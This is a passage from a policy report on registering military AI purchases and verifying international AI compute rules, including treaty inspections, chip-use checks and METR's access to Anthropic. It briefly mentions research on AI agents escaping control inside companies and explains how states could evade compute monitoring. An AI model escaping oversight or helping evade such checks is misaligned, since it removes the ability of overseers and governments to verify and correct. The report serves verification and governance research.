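| Drone | Main list |
| Office chatbot | Office list, unless there is evidence of operational use |
| Cloud contract | Infrastructure list, linked to any military AI known to run on it |
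| Software update | Main list, as a new entry linked to the old weapon |
| Free model | Main list if there is evidence of operational use, with a price of zero |

This rule has a weakness too, because manufacturers don't always disclose whether a function uses machine learning. The register could mark such entries as "possible" and leave them out of its totals.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that oversight of AI weapons should depend on how a system behaves rather than what it is meant to do. That makes sense for a regulator who can test the weapon, but outsiders mostly have contracts and brochures, which describe intentions. Descriptions of behaviour can also be unclear. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether a weapon that "selects" a target under the US definition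 of autonomy has done anything more than detect it.

### Why export control lists fit badly

Governments already have detailed lists of military goods, including the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which sets common export control standards. The list has entries for software and for technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains why these entries are hard to apply to AI.

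Software can fall under the controls if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. Technology falls under them only if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A basic learning algorithm usually doesn't count as "required" because it has so many other uses, even if the finished model is controlled. Training data is easier to classify once someone has selected and labelled it for a particular purpose. Many arms producers prepare their own data, which helps officials connect a model to a weapon.

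The drone's recognition software would therefore often qualify. The free model would generally be exempt because it is in the public domain, and so would a chatbot that anyone can buy without restrictions. The update might or might not qualify, since states interpret "specially designed" differently.

Brockmann describes export controls that apply to unlisted software if it is used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military purposes in countries under a UN arms embargo. Most armies fall outside both groups. Export lists also don't cover purchases from domestic suppliers, which provide much of the military AI that the United States and China buy.

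Brockmann suggests adding entries for particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, and asking states to specify which uses of AI should trigger controls. Both changes would make licences more informative, but a register would still need its own definition of military AI.

### A specimen record

OpenAI's June 2025 agreement with the Pentagon is unusually well documented. The U.S. Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced the award. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract data, has a copy of the award's database entry. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The documents cover this agreement and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

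The record below adapts the fields of SIPRI's arms transfers register. Each field has its own confidence rating, because the evidence for the supplier is much better than the evidence for delivery.

| Field | Entry | Sources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Announcement, database | High |
| Supplier | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | Announcement, database | High |
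| System | "Frontier AI" prototypes | Announcement, database | Medium |
| Function | Both warfighting and office work; division unknown | Announcement, contract documents | High for both uses |
| Stage | Prototype; end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027 | Database | High |
| Obligation | $2.0 million by 31 March 2026 | Database | High |
| Ceiling | $200 million or $1,999,999 | Announcement; database | Unresolved |
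| Delivery evidence | Later tools on classified networks reportedly build on the prototypes | Biddle | Medium |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of 100, and HigherGov describes the agreement as fully funded. The larger number may include work that the department would have to order separately, but the public entry doesn't explain the figure. The announcement places the work mainly in the Washington area, while the database lists Las Vegas.

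The delivery field shows why one purchase may need several linked records. In early 2026, OpenAI announced another agreement to deploy its systems, this time in classified environments. The announcement is good evidence that the company's military work moved beyond prototypes, but it doesn't prove that the department accepted any particular prototype.

Contract documents can create new uncertainties. One page describes a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely decline a request. OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that this was a rejected draft and that the final contract has no such language, but The Intercept had asked the government only for final contracts. A register should mark the wording as disputed until someone produces the signed version.

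Official databases can also contain false entries. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that a security researcher inserted two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI into federal records to expose a flaw, and that they were still there when Poulson wrote. SIPRI tried to find at least three independent sources for each system in its 2017 dataset but often couldn't, so it used colours to grade reliability. The *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), which covers 24 types of weapon that circle an area before attacking, uses "No Data Available" where its researchers found nothing. Both practices are better than leaving a blank, which a reader could mistake for a "no".

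### What unit could replace the TIV?

SIPRI can use production cost for aircraft because a second fighter costs nearly as much to build as the first, but software costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a company spends $15 million developing a target-recognition program. The cost per drone is $150,000 if an army installs it on 100 drones, and $1,500 if it installs it on 10,000. An analyst who fixed the unit value at $150,000 and multiplied it by the number of copies, as SIPRI does with weapons, would value the larger purchase at $1.5 billion.

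Counting money committed avoids this error, and the figure is available for many purchases, but the ranking depends on whether the register uses the announced ceiling or the obligation. OpenAI also has an October 2025 agreement with US Cyber Command, for which HigherGov lists $3.5 million as both the obligation and the maximum. The June agreement is 57 times larger by announced ceiling, but the Cyber Command agreement is 75 per cent larger by obligation. The Cyber Command agreement is described as "AI platform training", which may mean lessons for staff, so the agreement with the larger obligation may not have bought any new AI capability.

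The ranking of two armies can also reverse depending on whether the register counts systems or computing capacity. In a hypothetical case, one army buys recognition software for 10,000 drones, each with a small chip that performs 40 trillion operations per second. Another rents 2,000 H100s to run one intelligence model. The first army would rank higher by number of systems but lower by computing capacity.

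| Measure | Drone software | Intelligence model | Larger purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed | $20 million | $50 million | Intelligence model |
| Systems equipped | 10,000 | 1 | Drone software |
| Computing capacity (H100e) | About 200 | 2,000 | Intelligence model |

The number of systems is useful for comparing similar things, such as two countries' drones. It is little help with a program that has thousands of users, which could be counted as one system or thousands. Computing capacity is a useful measure for large models but makes drones look unimportant. It is also hard to work out how much capacity to attribute to an army that shares a data centre with commercial customers.

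Subscriptions are also hard to count. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating the software, usually through the cloud, so there may be no finished product to count. The system an army uses in December may differ from the one it tested in January. Annual obligations are the most practical main measure for such purchases. The register should also count systems within each function and give computing capacity where a source supports it. Combining all three measures into one score would require weights that nobody could justify.

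### Who would run it?

An independent research institute would be best placed to run a register built from public sources. SIPRI has the experience, but its funding could create a conflict of interest. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for Goussac and Boulanin's report, and both would appear in the register as buyers. That doesn't mean they influenced the report, but a register would be easier to trust if its core funding came from foundations, research councils or parliaments, and none of it from AI suppliers or defence ministries. A charitable trust and the EU's research programme supported the loitering munitions catalogue, so such funding exists, but a register would need funding that lasts longer than a project grant.

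CSET's Chinese awards and Brookings' Pentagon contracts come to about 2,000 a year, which gives a rough idea of the work. If each award or contract took three hours to read, classify and check, that would be 6,000 hours a year, or nearly four full-time jobs. Covering other countries and weapons without published contracts, and translating documents, could easily double that. Eight people at $150,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1.2 million a year.

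Quarterly updates would suit the Pentagon's 90-day delay in publishing contracts. A numbered annual edition would let researchers cite stable figures, and any change in the definition should also apply to earlier years. SIPRI gives users an address for reporting errors in its arms data. The register should do the same, publish a log of corrections, and let buyers and suppliers respond to disputed entries.

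The register should also save a copy of every source. Poulson reports that in late February 2026 the main US contract database began redirecting visitors to another government website, which requires an account to see OpenAI's Cyber Command agreement. The old database's data feed was still working when he wrote, but a register can't depend on it continuing to work.

To link to chip and data-centre datasets, the register would need to use the same names for companies and sites as they do. A reader could then look up the estimated computing capacity of the supplier in a cloud contract. The register must not attribute that capacity to the army, since a contract with Microsoft doesn't show how many of Microsoft's chips run military software.

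### Existing proposals

Most detailed proposals are for registers of chips. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk suggested recording each advanced chip's serial number and owner, and updating the entry whenever the chip changed owners. A government agency seemed the most likely operator, but the article also mentioned an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog.

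*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners report where their chips are, and rates such a registry as highly feasible within a year. It also proposes registering data centres that draw more than about 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start with the United States and its allies, which would track chips from factory to destruction and share limited, aggregated information about data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by having manufacturers report their output and its destinations to an international body, with inspectors comparing the reports with factory logs and shipping documents.

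These registries need legal powers that an open monitoring group lacks, and some need more new technology than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that international proposals depend on tools that aren't ready, such as meters built into chips. A list of owners could begin without them, but it would be easier to cheat. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry is a strong obstacle to secret training across many sites, because spreading the work out takes more hardware. Developers could still add older, unregistered chips and exceed a compute threshold unnoticed.

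There is much less on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members meeting in Geneva in June 2026 considered voluntary measures, including information exchanges. They reached no consensus. Russia opposed anything binding, and the United States did not attend. heise's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that one hope at a separate conference on responsible military AI was for a database of incidents. Such a database would complement a register of purchases, since incidents can reveal systems whose contracts are secret.

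### Could publication do harm?

An opponent could use a register to find targets. Precise locations are the main danger, and a purchase record doesn't need them, because the country and the buying organisation are enough. Delaying publication wouldn't help much with a data centre, which will still be there a year later, so the register should leave out any link between a military contract and a particular site unless the government has already published that link. Delay works better for urgent wartime orders, since researchers studying trends can wait a year.

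Suppliers may worry about trade secrets, but the register can publish a contract's total without the price of each licence, and it doesn't need a model's technical details. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* argues that states shouldn't use "national security" as a blanket justification for avoiding regulation, and calls for transparency about military AI. Withholding particular fields, with a reason for each, would meet most security concerns without hiding the whole purchase.

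Armies' incentive to hide their purchases is harder to deal with. An army that sees its notices in a foreign database may publish fewer of them or describe its purchases vaguely. The register could avoid citing sensitive documents individually, as CSET does with Chinese requests, and publish only totals from them. A restricted archive would let other researchers check the originals. Some sources might still disappear despite these precautions.

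Publication could also feed an arms race, especially if politicians quote the largest number available. A rival that reads about a $200 million agreement may feel more pressure to respond than one that reads about $2 million. SIPRI says it was founded on the belief that transparency and impartial analysis help calm tensions, but there is little direct evidence for this. A more modest defence of publication is that governments already react to rumours about military AI. Goussac and Boulanin note that reports from recent wars have strengthened the view that AI is central to modern warfare, although there is too little precise information to judge its effect. A register that put obligations first and marked unproven capabilities as unproven would at least give governments less to exaggerate.

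## Can open data show whether a rule is being kept?

Open data, such as a satellite image of an undeclared data centre, can sometimes show that someone has broken a rule. It can rarely show that everyone is keeping the rule, since even a hundred images with no undeclared data centre prove very little. Establishing compliance requires access to chips, records or staff. Some AI companies gave outsiders that kind of access in 2026, but the public still has to trust the outsiders about much of what they found.

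### Four possible rules

No treaty contains any of these rules yet.

| Rule | What open data could reveal | What it would miss | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Which developers have enough chips | What the chips did, and for how long | Accusing an efficient developer or missing a secret run |
| A limit on each country's AI chips | A minimum count | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad | Clearing a country that is over the limit |
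| States must declare AI data centres above 100 megawatts | Large undeclared sites | Small, disguised or divided sites | Treating an empty search as proof of compliance |
| No AI that attacks people without human approval | Contracts, tenders, makers' claims | Secret purchases, software settings, actual use | Mistaking a purchase for a forbidden use, or silence for restraint |

A cap on training runs is hard to check from outside because the largest data centres can finish a run so quickly. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100e, could perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly 32 hours at 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, or 63 hours with 16-bit ones. A satellite that photographed the site every week could miss the whole run, and a photograph taken during it would show no change to the building. Open data can still rule out small developers, since one with only 2,000 H100e would need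 about two years, assuming it rents no chips elsewhere.

Outside estimates could lead to a false accusation, because they have typically put Anthropic's training compute too high. Analysts can also miss a training run entirely. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to a review by the independent evaluator METR, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

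A cap on training compute might not slow AI down much even if everyone kept to it. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats this as a separate problem. Proof that a model stayed under the limit doesn't show that the limit reduces the danger.

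For chip stocks, the answer depends on where negotiators set the limit. China's count of legal chips was about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and adding Epoch AI's range for diverted chips raises the total to 1.5–2.8 million. If the limit were 1 million, China would be over it on legal chips alone, unless many of its older chips had worn out. If the limit were 2 million, China would be under it on legal chips alone, but the total with diverted chips could fall on either side. A national limit also wouldn't stop developers from renting data centres in other countries, a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions.

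Open monitoring is best suited to a rule that large data centres must be declared, because analysts can compare the declared list with the sites they observe. Sites near the size threshold would still be hard to judge. Epoch's method would give a site estimated at 120 megawatts an 80 per cent range of about 86–168 megawatts, so its owner could plausibly say it was too small to declare. A developer could also build two 90-megawatt sites, link them by fibre-optic cable and declare neither.

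The military ban is harder to verify than it looks. A single forbidden item proves a breach of a complete ban, but only if inspectors can recognise it. A single setting may determine whether a targeting program waits for a person's approval. Contracts rarely describe such settings, and the most sensitive contracts are secret. A battlefield video could show a drone hitting a vehicle without showing whether anyone approved the attack.

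### What an empty search is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has an undeclared AI data centre. Epoch's dataset covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so we can generously assume that a search would have a 46 per cent chance of finding the site if it exists.

Now imagine 1,000 countries in this position. Of the 200 that have a site, the search exposes 92 and misses 108. The other 800 have nothing to find. The search therefore comes up empty in 908 countries, and 108 of those have a hidden site:

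108 ÷ 908 ≈ 12 per cent

Finding nothing has lowered the probability from 20 per cent to 12. Other detection rates give these results:

| Chance of finding the site, if it exists | Probability of a site after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 46% | 12% |
| 79% | 5% |
| 96% | 1% |

The 30 and 79 per cent rows are the ends of Epoch's confidence interval for its own coverage. A second search with the same odds would lower the probability to about 7 per cent if it were fully independent of the first, but searching the same permits and news reports again would mostly miss the same sites.

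Using 46 per cent is generous because most of the owners in Epoch's dataset weren't hiding their sites, and many announced them. A government with a secret data centre would not announce it, and could read Epoch's published methods to learn which generators, fans and substations to disguise. This risk is hard to avoid, because publishing the methods is one of the reasons to trust the data. Analysts should expect to find no secret data centre in an honest country, but also in one that hides things well, so an empty search does little to tell them apart. If concealment cut the chance of detection to 10 per cent, finding nothing would lower the probability only from 20 per cent to 18.

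A positive finding is much stronger evidence. Suppose the search also wrongly reports an undeclared site in 5 per cent of the countries that have none, perhaps because analysts misidentify a warehouse or misread a permit. It would then produce 92 correct reports and 40 false ones, so about 70 per cent of its reports would be correct. That is ample reason to ask a government for an explanation or to send an inspector, but a poor basis for announcing a violation.

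### Satellites and inspectors in past treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with concealment partly by banning it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Ten clauses forbid interference with "national technical means" (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors). Another seven forbid concealment, and all 17 come from bilateral treaties.

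A similar clause in an AI agreement would make concealment itself a breach. If a government built a roof over a data centre's cooling towers, other states could object to the roof without proving what was under it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that an AI treaty with many members protect states' own monitoring, which would be new for a multilateral agreement.

Governments can learn things from their own satellites and intercepted messages that commercial images don't show, but they may be unwilling to publish this evidence because it could expose how they got it. Open data can help, because a government that learned of a site from a secret source could point to it on a commercial image for others to examine.

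Satellites can't see inside a building, so many treaties added inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections lasted 13 years. In the database's bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

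These figures only loosely support a permanent inspectorate for any AI treaty with many members. The 47.4 per cent could represent as few as 9 cases out of 19, and the data cover what negotiators agreed to, which may differ from what caught violators. The analysis also began at a two-day research event.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity could trigger an inspection automatically. This is an advantage over waiting for an accusation, because states have hesitated in the past to accuse a country with a powerful ally. But members would first have to agree how many false alarms they could tolerate. With the numbers in the example above, three inspections in ten would find nothing wrong.

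Inspecting AI would also be harder than inspecting chemical weapons. Finding the nerve agent sarin shows a violation because sarin has no civilian use, but AI chips have both civilian and military uses. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, since international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

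### Six ways to check how chips are used

An inspector standing in a data centre can count the chips, but can't tell by looking whether they are training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. Inspectors have to check that declared computing was what the owner says it was, and that nobody did any undeclared computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, they identify six largely independent approaches:

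| Approach | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common; verification needs more research | A supplier could build in a weakness |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
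| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing | Needs research | Requires separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Has precedents | People may lie successfully |
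| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Exists | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each of the six approaches could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that violators could probably get around the three technical ones until research makes substantial progress. They describe satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to the six.

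Power meters could help check a company's account of how it used its data centre. Suppose the company declares that the data centre spent 20 of the past 30 days training one model and nine days running others, but the meters recorded full use for all 30 days. The company would then have to explain the remaining day. Inspectors would also re-run samples of the declared training on a trusted computer, because the company could otherwise invent work to account for that day.

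The bookkeeping would have to be very exact. A 5 per cent error over 30 days would equal 36 hours of full use, and Colossus 2 could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ in less time than that. A higher cap would be easier to enforce at such a site, and so would a rule about the site's total computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that power and bandwidth meters can't show what a chip is calculating. It reports that experts disagree widely about whether verification between states could be built into chips. The most optimistic estimate that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible.

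Governments could start with attestations, which are signed statements by a developer that it has kept a particular rule. An attestation is only a claim, but it gives an inspector or a whistleblower something specific to contradict, and a law can punish a false one. The board also describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies check for that notification before they supply the chips. This is technically feasible now, but it would be a weak check on a developer such as Google, which owns many of its chips and would be checking itself.

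The hardware approaches would help little with a small military system, because Baker and colleagues deal with computing that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Checking a ban on such a system would depend mainly on people who know how the army has set it up. Protected whistleblowers therefore matter most for this rule, where public records are weakest, but soldiers and contractors who disclose classified information take a much greater risk than AI company employees.

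### METR at Anthropic

METR spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal data on training compute, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and it interviewed staff. METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

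METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and report that evidence had been redacted. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

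Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. The risk of speeding up other developers is a serious reason to redact, because METR was concerned about the speed of AI progress and a published recipe could increase it. But Anthropic, the company under review, still decided which evidence the public would see.

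Readers can check whether METR's conclusions fit the figures it was able to publish. One of these is that Anthropic's test scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5–2.8). Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's judgement about what caused the faster growth or what may happen next.

METR shows some signs of independent judgement. It takes donations but no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning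 threshold.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that none of the companies had withheld information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. But the report dealt with the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies, and research methods are probably closer to the secrets that competitors want.

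Cotra (2026), of METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the investigators. A numerical rule would avoid some of this difficulty. "No training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP" is precise enough to disprove, and an evaluator who had seen the records could confirm it without publishing a training method. The public would still have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, but that judgement would be much simpler than the one METR had to make about the causes of faster research.

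Anthropic has since given METR ongoing access under a separate arrangement. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly. Evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

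Even METR still can't see model architecture. If the restriction covers the number of active parameters, METR couldn't calculate training compute from a model's size and would have to use records of chip hours. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative.

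### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on the oversight of advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to control risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have internal teams test those controls, bring in independent external auditors or evaluators, and set up an independent board committee to review the results.

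The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal system of regulation. According to the document, its measures could later become law. The public can check whether a company has named an auditor and formed a committee. It may not be able to read the auditor's findings, because the reports go to the committee and Hindustan Times mentions no duty to publish them. The companies also choose their own auditors. The accord as reported doesn't limit how many chips a company has or how large its training runs are, so an auditor could confirm that every control was working as intended without disclosing either figure.

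In November, six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a second voluntary agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to disclose the abilities and risks of their leading models. Those disclosures could give the public more to check than the White House accord does. But Google and Meta, which signed that accord, have not joined the Paris call, and neither have the governments of the United States and China. It isn't yet clear how anyone would enforce the promises.
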